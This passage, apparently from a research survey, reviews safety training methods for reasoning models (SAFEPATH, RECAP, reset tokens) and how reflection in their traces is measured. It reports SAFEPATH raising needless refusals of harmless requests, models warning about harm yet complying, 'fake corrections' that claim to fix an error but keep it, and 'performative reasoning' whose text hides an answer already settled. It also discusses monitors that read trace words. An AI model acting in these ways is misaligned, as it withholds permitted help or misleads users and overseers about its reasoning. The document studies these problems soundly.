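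| Measure | R1-Qwen 7B | With SAFEPATH | R1-Llama 8B | With SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, StrongReject | 49.2% | 10.4% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmfulness, BeaverTails | 41.4% | 12.7% | 36.2% | 7.7% |
| MATH-500 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| GPQA | 54.6% | 51.0% | 44.4% | 48.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The perfect score needs some caution. With no harmful answers to 60 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

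The phrase also works without any training. Inserting it lowered R1-Llama 8B's harmfulness score on StrongReject from 37.3% to 9.8%. It worked better at the start of the trace than at the end, by 18.1 points in this model and 30.4 in R1-Qwen 7B. This is probably mostly because the model has already worked out the harmful answer by the end of a trace, though the wording used there was also slightly different ("Wait, lastly we need to think about safety").

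As in arithmetic, a phrase that leaves the verdict open is less risky than one that states it. Jeung and colleagues also trained R1-Llama 8B to open with "I think it's a harmful request". This cut its harmfulness score on BeaverTails to 2.7%, but its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.6%. In one example, the model called a currency conversion problem harmful and refused to solve it. With the SAFEPATH phrase, it thought about safety and then did the conversion.

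Jeung and colleagues' main results don't cover needless refusals, but *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports them for R1-Qwen 7B. On harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous, SAFEPATH raised the model's needless refusals from 1.6% to 41.2%. This is probably because the original recipe trains this model only on harmful prompts, so it gets no examples of when to leave the phrase out.

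In the same tests, SAFEPATH raised the share of safe responses to openly harmful requests from 72% to 100%. At these rates, if 1,000 requests sounded dangerous but only ten were harmful, SAFEPATH would prevent about three harmful answers and cause about 390 more needless refusals. The increase in needless refusals would be much smaller in ordinary use, where most requests don't sound dangerous.

In a second retest, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied SAFEPATH to small Qwen3 models and found almost no effect in either direction. The rate of harmful responses on StrongReject went from 66.5% to 60.1% in the smallest model, from 36.1% to 36.4% in the next and from 8.3% to 7.4% in the 4-billion-parameter one. Needless refusals stayed below 5%. The training may have been too light, because Lee and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in every method they compared,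 and SAFEPATH's original recipe has at most 100 steps. Either way, the results for the R1 models don't establish that the recipe works on other models.

Lee and colleagues' own method suggests that these models can recognise harm but often don't use that ability. They told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its reasoning, and kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model on these responses, with the instruction removed, and on its normal answers to harmless requests. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful responses on StrongReject fell from 36.1% to 9.6%, needless refusals rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, and average reasoning accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

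### Rewarding recovery from a flawed start

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, works much like training on planted errors. It uses reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the requests in the first two groups, the reasoning trace begins with up to 500 words of bad reasoning by another model. This opening leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there, and the reward depends only on its final answer, so it has to abandon the opening's line of reasoning to score well. Training doesn't make the model more likely to produce the opening.

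The fairest comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. These are the results for R1-Llama 8B:

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after a flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests, XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
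| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024, solved at least once in 16 attempts | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The WildJailbreak result matters most because it shows that the model learned more than how to spot inserted text. The prompts in that test had no flawed openings, yet the model reflected in 74.2% of its traces, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. The safety gain also doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge. Human annotators rated 92.8% of a sample of RECAP responses safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training, and three judge models gave similar figures.

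RECAP's advantage in avoiding needless refusals is less reliable. In R1-Qwen 14B, ordinary training and RECAP both gave 96.8% helpful answers on XSTest. When Peng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without the mathematics problems and used flawed openings only for harmful requests, the gap between the two methods was 1.6 points instead of 13.9. RECAP seems to avoid the large increase in refusals that Fu and colleagues found with SAFEPATH, but these results come from RECAP's developers.

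The method worked only when the openings were flawed. When Peng and colleagues used openings with safe reasoning, the model did worse than with no openings, presumably because it could earn the reward by following them. A similar problem arose in SCoRe, where the model learned to repeat its first answer. Using flawed openings for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for three-quarters, because the model then got no practice at starting well by itself.

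After a flawed opening, the model often recovered late, with 68.9% of first reflections coming after the first quarter of its own reasoning and 12% in the last quarter. A trained model can apparently recover later than an untrained one, which seems to need the safety cue early.

The RECAP model sometimes corrects flawed reasoning without stating that it is doing so. In one harmless request from the paper, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The flawed opening states that the question is unsafe and that the model should refuse. The RECAP model then writes that it will offer alternatives instead and explains how to stop the process, but it never withdraws the claim that the question is unsafe.

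### A token that withdraws the answer

A model can't delete text it has already written, but the software that delivers the answer can. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when an answer was becoming unsafe. The model then starts again, with the abandoned text still available to it, and the software shows the user only what follows the token.

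In the first stage of training, the models learned to imitate examples in which a partial unsafe answer was followed by a reset and a safe answer. In the second, they learned from pairs of responses to favour a reset after an unsafe beginning and to avoid resets that replaced a safe answer with an unsafe one. The first stage alone had little effect because the models rarely reset. After the second, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

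Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts, about ten times the rate at which the comparison model gave unsafe answers. In one example, it wrote a refusal, withdrew it and refused again. None of the training pairs discourages replacing one safe answer with another. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the visible answer by about a second and reduced useful output by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

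Peng and colleagues later trained R1-Llama 8B to use the reset token. It gave safe answers to 84.4% of StrongReject prompts, compared with 73.5% after plain fine-tuning and 96.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Helpful answers on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 75.0%, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 70% to 60%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the token from the effect of the training method, so it doesn't show that resets are a bad idea.

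Later versions of backtracking discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that restarting is wasteful when only one phrase in pages of acceptable output is toxic, and lets the model return to any point and replace the passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model write one token for the kind of violation and another for how far to go back.

### Stating a concern and going ahead

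A model that notices a harmful purpose may warn about it and help anyway. Fu and colleagues sorted 900 responses by GPT-OSS-20B to requests whose harmful purpose was not stated outright. The model's reasoning effort setting changes how long it thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Missed the harm | Warned and complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
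| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Longer reasoning mostly helped the model notice the harm. It was less effective at stopping the model from going ahead once it had noticed. Such cases made up about a fifth of the unsafe responses at low effort and over two-fifths at high effort. Models in arithmetic experiments also sometimes catch a mistake and then repeat it, but a script marks those answers wrong. A harmful answer with a warning can look responsible to a reader who skims it.

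Safety phrases in a trace are weak evidence that a model is behaving safely. On the most adversarial prompts in Jeung and colleagues' tests, R1-Llama 8B with SAFEPATH wrote its safety phrase more than eight times per response on average, yet about 26% of the attacks still succeeded. The model also wrote the phrase on about one in five MATH-500 problems, which contained nothing unsafe.

Reflection can probably help only as much as the model's existing knowledge of harm allows. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports that models with weak safety training, such as Vicuna, refuse erratically under defences based on self-reflection. Developers could build in knowledge of harm earlier, during pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflection at that stage lowered the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89%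 to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version.

All of these experiments deal with harmful requests or harmful text, and none tests whether a model reconsiders a dishonest plan of its own, such as hiding a shortcut from the user. In such cases the request may be innocent, so a phrase that prompts the model to think about safety might not lead it to notice the dishonesty. RECAP's approach could in principle extend to these cases by using a dishonest plan as the flawed opening. Like SCoRe's bonus, its reward doesn't depend on the wording of the trace, so it puts no direct pressure on the written reasoning. But although a judge can often recognise a harmful answer by reading it, it would have to know what the model had left out to recognise a dishonest one.

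## Measuring reflection in generated text

A script can check whether a model's final answer is correct more easily than whether the model reconsidered anything along the way. Searching the text for words like "wait" takes the least work. Using a judge model takes more, but it can also find checks that contain none of those words. Planting errors takes the most work and shows how closely the words correspond to real mistakes.

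### Which words to count

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, counted a response as reflective if it contained at least one of 17 terms. The terms were "wait", five verbs spelled both with and without a hyphen (recheck, rethink, reconsider, re-examine and re-evaluate), and six verbs followed by "again" (check, try, think, consider, examine and evaluate). By this measure, R1-Qwen 1.5B reflected in nearly all its solutions to MATH-500 problems, and the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B in 0.6%. "Wait" made up about 97.2% of the cases detected in the R1 model.

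Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their list of 15 terms, which includes "recheck", "double-check", "think again" and "go over the steps". They were studying base models, whose output often goes off topic, and they found that "wait" and "try again" produced many false hits. On R1-Qwen 1.5B, their list would miss nearly everything that Zhu and colleagues detected, so the right list depends on the model.

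Even in a reasoning model, "wait" doesn't always introduce a check, so a count of the word will include uses that aren't checks. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reproduces a trace in which R1-Llama 8B works out a woman's income from duck eggs. The model writes "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs in the morning" and carries on to the next sum. Later it writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps" and goes back over the calculation.

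Common words cause more trouble. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI counted ten reflective words, a list merged from three people's suggestions that includes "but" and "check". A sentence like "The shop has 20 boxes, but only 17 are full" would add to that count. "Check" can describe a first look as well as a second one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model plans to try values of k in turn: "If not, increase k and check again." The model isn't reconsidering anything, but "check again" is on even their strict list.

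Kou and colleagues applied DeepSeek's ten-word list to OLMo-3, and their results show how much the words other than "wait" matter. Before reinforcement learning, the ten words appeared 13.7 times per 1,000 tokens and "wait" only 4.9 times, so the other nine made up nearly two-thirds of the count. After training, the full count less than doubled, to 25.8, while "wait" rose 2.5-fold, to 12.4. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is a more extreme case. It rarely writes "wait" but opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times per 1,000 tokens, so it would look very reflective on DeepSeek's list and hardly reflective on a count of "wait" alone. Some of those sentences may raise real objections, but the count doesn't measure how many.

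Model families also tend to use different phrases. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models used "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed list still works across families, because the most frequent reflection words in three other models overlapped strongly with their list. But the words common to all three include "but", "check" and "maybe", which would be frequent in almost any written mathematics.

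Capitalization and punctuation can matter as much as the choice of words to search for. In Kou and colleagues' sample from GPT-OSS-120B, most uses of "wait" opened a sentence, but none had the exact form "Wait," at low reasoning effort, and only 9.9% did at high effort. A search for "Wait," would therefore miss nearly all of them. Searching the finished text is also safer than searching the model's tokens, because "Wait,", "Wait" and "wait" can be split into tokens differently.

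Phrase counts are also weak evidence that a training method works. Chen and colleagues counted phrases like "I was wrong" to test whether their model had learned to recover from errors or had only memorised a template. A model that had memorised the template would also write those phrases.

### Turning counts into rates

Longer text tends to contain more of any given word. On GSM8K, *ReflCtrl* counted 10,722 reflective steps in the traces of R1-Qwen 7B and 5,981 in those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model also wrote nearly twice as many steps in total, so the reflective share was almost the same, at 23.0% for the larger model and 23.4% for the smaller one.

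The same correction for length might remove much of the rise that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, a 5- to 7-fold increase in the count of reflective words during training. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics questions were about eight times as long as its base model's. The two measurements come from different sets of text, so one can't simply be divided by the other, but R1-Zero may not have used the ten words any more often per 1,000 tokens than it did at the start.

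Raw counts are just as hard to interpret when they fall. In *Done Is Better than Perfect* (2025), training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model to reason in separate turns cut its uses of "Wait" on MATH-500 from 13,993 to 1,651, while its uses of "Verify" rose from 124 to 249. It's unclear from the counts alone whether the model reflected less often or just wrote less, and the paper calls these words only a proxy.

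Counting the share of responses that contain a reflection word doesn't remove the effect of length. If a word appears independently $\lambda$ times per 1,000 tokens, the probability that a response of $L$ tokens contains it at least once is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda L / 1000}$$

At one occurrence per 1,000 tokens, the word would appear in 39% of 500-token responses and 99% of 5,000-token responses.

Some changes are too large for response length to explain. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to describe a physical system before calculating. The share of responses with words like "wait" or "verify" fell from 61.8% to 1.0%, while accuracy on three benchmarks changed by −1.7 to +2.5 points. By the formula, length alone could explain that fall only if responses had become nearly 100 times shorter.

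Grouping responses by question inflates the figure further. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and counted a question as reflective if any response contained reflection. If each response had an independent 5% chance of containing reflection, 34% of questions would be counted as reflective.

The rate per 1,000 tokens avoids these problems, but it is only comparable between models under the same sampling settings. During reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's rate of "wait" rose 2.5-fold when measured at a temperature of 1.0 and 15-fold at 0.6. The rate also depends on the task and prompt. In Kou and colleagues' tests, the trained model wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K and 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, where it answered science and engineering questions after five worked examples.

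Reflection words can look like a sign of failure because models use them more on hard problems. *Pensez* (2025), a study of a French-language reasoning model, counts 2,101 uses of "wait," 1,830 of them in wrong answers. Wrong answers may be longer, or more common on the hard problems where models check more. *ReflCtrl* reports that R1-Llama 8B reflected in 25.8% of steps on easy GSM8K questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Among questions of similar difficulty, the reflection rate had no relationship with accuracy.

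### Using a judge model

A judge model reads a response and decides whether it contains reflection, so it can recognise a check in any wording. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI gave DeepSeek-V3 a description of reflection and two to four examples, then asked it whether a response openly acknowledged and addressed an error. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 120 questions from each of three benchmarks.

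| Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Code reasoning (CRUXEval-O) | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. This judge rarely labelled text as reflective when it wasn't, but it missed between 24% and 39% of real cases. Multiplying the share it labelled as reflective by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough estimate of the true share. If it labelled 40% of GSM8K responses as reflective, the true share would be about 0.40 × 0.95 / 0.71, or 54%.

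The missed cases also distort the split between named and silent recoveries. Essential AI counted every right answer without a detected admission of error as a silent recovery, so it miscounted a named recovery as silent whenever the judge missed the admission. The reported growth in named recoveries is still informative if recall stayed about the same across checkpoints. If later checkpoints admitted errors in more standard phrases, recall would have risen, and some of the growth would come from better detection.

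Judges also produce false positives. In one response from Liu and colleagues, the model looks for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. It tries 496, rules it out and tries 492. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled this as self-reflection, although the model was only working through candidates. To filter out such cases, they cross-checked the judge against their keyword list. This removes many false positives, but it also discards reflection that uses none of the keywords, which the judge was meant to find.

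### A judge that got the trend backwards

Kou and colleagues tested two judges on 60 sentences that OLMo-3 had written before reinforcement learning or late in it. The judges labeled whether each sentence revised earlier work, for example by changing a value or restarting a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without seeing the judges' labels. The researchers chose the sample to include enough sentences with reflection markers, so they weighted the results to estimate rates for all sentences.

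| Labels from | Agreement with the annotators (κ) | Revisions before | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | – | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.71 | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The rate of revision rose about twelvefold with training according to the human labels, but fell by half according to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-OSS-20B got the trend right, even though its agreement with the annotators was only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's.

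The agreement score, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labeller's positive labels were spread at random over the items. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends on the total number of disagreements, regardless of which checkpoint they come from. In this invented example, people and a judge label 100 sentences from before training and 100 from after.

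| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions by human labels | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, found by the judge | 10 | 16 |
| False positives from the judge | 18 | 0 |
| Revisions by the judge's labels | 28 | 16 |

The human labelers and the judge agree on 178 of the 200 sentences, so $p_o$ is 0.89. People label 15% of the sentences as revisions and the judge labels 22%, so $p_e$ is 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.78, or 0.696. That gives κ = 0.194 / 0.304 = 0.64. From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, the human count of revisions doubles, but the judge's count falls by nearly half because all its false positives are in the earlier text. Errors spread evenly over both checkpoints would usually weaken a trend without reversing it.

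In the real audit, Qwen2.5-7B also labelled far too many sentences in the earlier text as revisions. The weighting can enlarge such mistakes, since one mislabelled sentence may represent many unsampled ones. The human figures are uncertain too. The 95% interval for the 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so "twelvefold" is only a rough estimate. The annotators also agreed on labels through discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have differed. The audit does establish that a respectable kappa doesn't guarantee that a measured trend is correct.

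A judge's score also doesn't carry over from one sample to another. In two other audits by Kou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's kappa for detecting revisions was 0.19 and 0.30. The 0.19 is partly due to the rarity of revisions in that sample, which lowers kappa even when most labels match. Rarity doesn't explain the 0.30, because that sample contained many revisions, of which the judge found only 26.8%.

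### Testing the word as an alarm

The planted-error test by Kou and colleagues needs no judge. It treats a reflection marker as an alarm and measures how often it goes off with and without an error:

1. Take the beginning of a solution in which every step is correct.
2. Make a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
3. Have the model continue both versions.
4. Record whether a marker appears within the first two sentences of each continuation.

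In the pencil example, one version would contain "17 × 24 = 408" and the other "17 × 24 = 398". A "Wait" soon after 398 is a hit, and a "Wait" soon after 408 is a false alarm. The hit rate, HR, is the share of faulty versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of correct versions followed by one. Two measures from signal detection theory combine them:

$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FA})$$

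$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FA})\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct work, and it is 0 if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, $c$, measures how readily the model writes the marker overall. It is positive if the model tends not to write the marker, negative if it tends to write it, and 0 if it misses errors at the same rate as it raises false alarms.

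These are the results for "wait" in OLMo-3:

| | HR | FA | z(HR) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

(The rounded rates give 1.30 for the last $d'$, and the published value is 1.29.)

After training, the model wrote "wait" more often, including after correct steps, but it also distinguished errors from correct work much better. This contradicted Kou and colleagues' prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors.

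"Wait" became 2.5 times as frequent per 1,000 tokens, but the share of correct steps followed by "Wait" rose by only about a quarter. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, because the alarm test records a chain like "Wait, wait" once and a word count records it twice.

The alarm was less sensitive with a longer list of markers, including "hmm" and "actually". Its $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09, but both values were lower than those for "wait" alone. Reinforcement learning had a different effect on models already fine-tuned on traces. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think, $d'$ for the longer list fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and $c$ rose from −0.20 to −0.05, so the model became slightly less likely to write a marker.

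The test covers only planted arithmetic errors. If a model's own errors are harder for it to notice, its hit rate on them will be lower. A hit also doesn't mean that the model then found or fixed the mistake.

### What a "wait" says about the step before it

A person reading a trace usually wants to know something the hit rate doesn't give directly, which is how likely it is that a step is wrong when a "wait" follows it. That also depends on how common errors are. If a share $p$ of steps is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

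$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{p \times \mathrm{HR}}{p \times \mathrm{HR} + (1 - p) \times \mathrm{FA}}$$

Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong, so that 10,000 steps contain 1,000 errors, and that the rates from the planted-error test apply.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps followed by "wait" | 471 | 737 |
| Correct steps followed by "wait" | 1,791 | 2,286 |
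| Chance of an error, given a "wait" | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Chance of an error, given no "wait" | 6.8% | 3.8% |

Despite the large improvement in sensitivity, the chance that a given "wait" follows an error rises only from about 21% to 24%. About three-quarters of "waits" still follow correct steps, because correct steps are much more common. If only 1% of steps were wrong, the chance would rise from 2.3% to 2.8%.

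The error rate changes more for steps not followed by "wait", falling from 6.8% before training to 3.8% after. Someone who rereads only the steps followed by "wait" would have about a third more steps to read in the trained model's work, but would catch 737 of the 1,000 errors instead of 471.

A person who sees "wait" has reason to check the step, but in this example the step is correct about three times out of four. An automatic monitor that treats the word as a sign of doubt has a further problem, because the word can be stronger evidence of a mistake in one version of a model than in another. A threshold set before training would raise more alarms afterwards even if the model made no more errors. Kou and colleagues expected such monitors to become less precise as training went on, but didn't test this. At the rates for OLMo-3, precision would improve slightly if errors stayed equally common,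 but would fall if training also made them much rarer, as it is meant to.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about how much a model reflects if the report of it includes:

1. The full word list with its spelling rules, and a separate figure for "wait", so that "but" and "check" can't drive the result unnoticed.
2. Occurrences per 1,000 tokens, the total number of tokens, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit.
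3. The problems, prompt, temperature and length limit, which should be the same for every model in the comparison.
4. The same measurements for the model before the training in question.
5. For a judge model, its prompt and its precision and recall against human labels, separately for each checkpoint.
6. The rates from the human labels beside the judge's rates. About 200 randomly chosen sentences per checkpoint are enough to estimate a rate of 15% to within about five points.
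7. If anyone will use a marker as a warning, its hit and false-alarm rates for the exact version of the model in use, and an estimate of how often that model's steps are wrong.

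## Testing whether written reflection changes the answer

A "Wait" soon after a wrong step is some evidence that the model detected the error, but the text that follows may not correct it. Researchers disagree about how much that text usually affects the answer. Some think it mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached, so the model only appears to deliberate. Others think it marks points where the model's answer is still changing.

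### One trace, four answers

Suppose a model is asked how many handshakes take place if six people each shake hands with everyone else once. The correct answer is 15. In this invented trace, the model reaches an answer four times.

| Text | Interim answer | Effect of the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| "Each person greets four others, so 6 × 4 / 2 = 12." | 12 | – |
| "Wait, let me check. 6 × 4 is 24, and half of that is 12." | 12 | Does nothing: the answer stays wrong |
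| "Hmm, I'll count person by person. 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15." | 15 | Corrects the answer |
| "Let me verify. Everyone greets five others, and 6 × 5 / 2 = 15." | 15 | Confirms the right answer |

The trace contains three reflections, one of each kind, so each kind has a rate of 33%. If every reflection that leaves the answer unchanged counts as confirmation, 67% are confirmatory and 33% corrective. One of the two reflections that started from a wrong answer fixed it, so the recovery rate is 50%. The harm rate is zero because the only reflection that started from a right answer kept it.

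These rates can give very different impressions. If the model confirmed the answer 15 in seven more reflections, only one reflection in ten would be corrective, but the recovery rate would still be 50%.

The interim answers also don't show whether counting person by person caused the change, since the model might have switched to 15 anyway. Other tests can help determine whether it did.

| Test | Procedure | Can show | Can't show |
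|---|---|---|---|
| Extract interim answers | Another model lists each answer in the trace, and a script marks it right or wrong | When the written answer changes | What caused the change |
| Delete or replace a passage | The model continues many times with the passage and many times without it | How much the passage affects the final answer | Whether the model reasons in the way the passage describes |
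| Read activations with a probe | A small classifier predicts the final answer from the model's activations | When information about the answer is present in the model | Whether the model is using that information |
| Steer | Software adds a direction to the activations as the model writes | Whether the direction affects the text or the answer | Whether the answer changed because of the written reflection |

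### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) extracted interim answers from 3,427 traces by each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They had GPT-OSS-120B read the numbered lines of each trace and list those that gave an answer to the question. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute. It splits a trace at words like "Wait" and finds the earliest piece containing the model's final answer. In the handshake trace, this would find the first 15 and miss both 12s.

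Over 90% of the reflections in the reasoning traces Kang and colleagues analyzed left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A second experiment suggests that reflection is more useful. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Early stopping left 19.1% of answers wrong, compared with 15.3% when the model continued, so continuing avoided a net one in five of those errors. Some of that difference may come from the detector stopping too early. Still, reflection can correct a worthwhile share of wrong answers even when almost all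 of it confirms the first answer.

The method also leaves out everything before the first answer. If a model writes 398 halfway through a longer problem and corrects it to 408 before reaching any answer, the correction doesn't count as a reflection, even though it may be why the first answer is right.

### What models learn from reflective traces

Kang and colleagues also varied the amount of reflection in training data. They took traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, cut them after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model finish each one. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the six resulting datasets, which had 28 million tokens each.

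When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the sixth-answer cuts scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the first-answer cuts, even though the sixth-answer dataset covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces helped by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

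Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves either. The researchers collected about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace that fixed a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They then varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on no corrective traces and 5.3% of the time when trained only on corrective traces. For Qwen, the rates were 4.1% and 3.6%.

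Chen and colleagues' Reflective Recovery beat ordinary fine-tuning, but they measured only final accuracy, so better first answers could also explain the gain. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Incomplete, shallow and fake corrections

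Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), compared a model's first full solution with its later solutions in the same trace. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond and excluded cases where both the first and later solutions were right. In the remaining cases, the models replaced a wrong first solution with a right one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time, and replaced a right one with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time.

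Despite these figures, another of their experiments suggests that later solutions rarely harm the final answer. Dropping them changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and saved many tokens, for example 45% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

The stopping rule probably matters here. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly paused the model, asked for a short answer with four differently worded prompts, and stopped it only when the answers agreed. Kang and colleagues' detector stopped at the first written answer, even if the model was still unsure of it, and lost 3.8 points.

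Jiang and colleagues also graded the reflections themselves:

- **Completeness.** The model continues several times from the point where a reflection began. A judge model picks the most thorough continuation and turns it into a checklist of corrective actions. The score is the share of the list that the original reflection covered.
- **Depth.** A stronger model writes the shortest series of steps that would lead to a correct fix. The score is the share of those steps, in order, that the reflection completed.

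Between Qwen3-8B's first and last solutions, the number of reflections fell by 62.5%, completeness by 68.2% and depth by 82.1%. Some decline is reasonable, because a model that has already solved a problem has less to check. The scores are also hard to interpret when the earlier work needed no correction.

The evidence on fake corrections is more worrying. The researchers inserted a message saying there was an error early in the trace and observed how Qwen3-8B responded. A true correction fixes the error, while in a fake one the model changes the wording but keeps the faulty reasoning. For example, it might write "Right, everyone greets five others" and then calculate 6 × 4 / 2 again. During the first solution, 67.1% of corrections were true and 32.4% were fake. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake and the model refused to correct the error in another 31.1%, which leaves about 5% true.

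By the later solutions, the model had written much more text that relied on the early error, which would make the error harder to undo. The experiment also tested how the model responds to an outside message, so it doesn't establish how often spontaneous reflections are fake. It does show that an admission of error is poor evidence of a correction unless the later steps use the corrected value.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

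Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what two large models wrote with what their activations revealed. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions with four options, from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's eventual choice in three ways:

1. A probe read the activations up to that point.
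2. The researchers cut the trace there and forced the model to answer.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which option the model was heading for, if any.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to predict accurately. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a simpler probe that read one token at a time.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers could predict the choice early, well before Gemini could predict it from the text. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put R1's confidence in its choice above 90% from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the measured confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

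The text lagged behind the activations much less on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU-Redux. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text still lagged noticeably on hard questions.

Boppana and colleagues then looked for turning points (backtracking, new insights and reconsideration). They split the MMLU-Redux traces by whether the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

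| Turning points per 100 steps | Confidence always high | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
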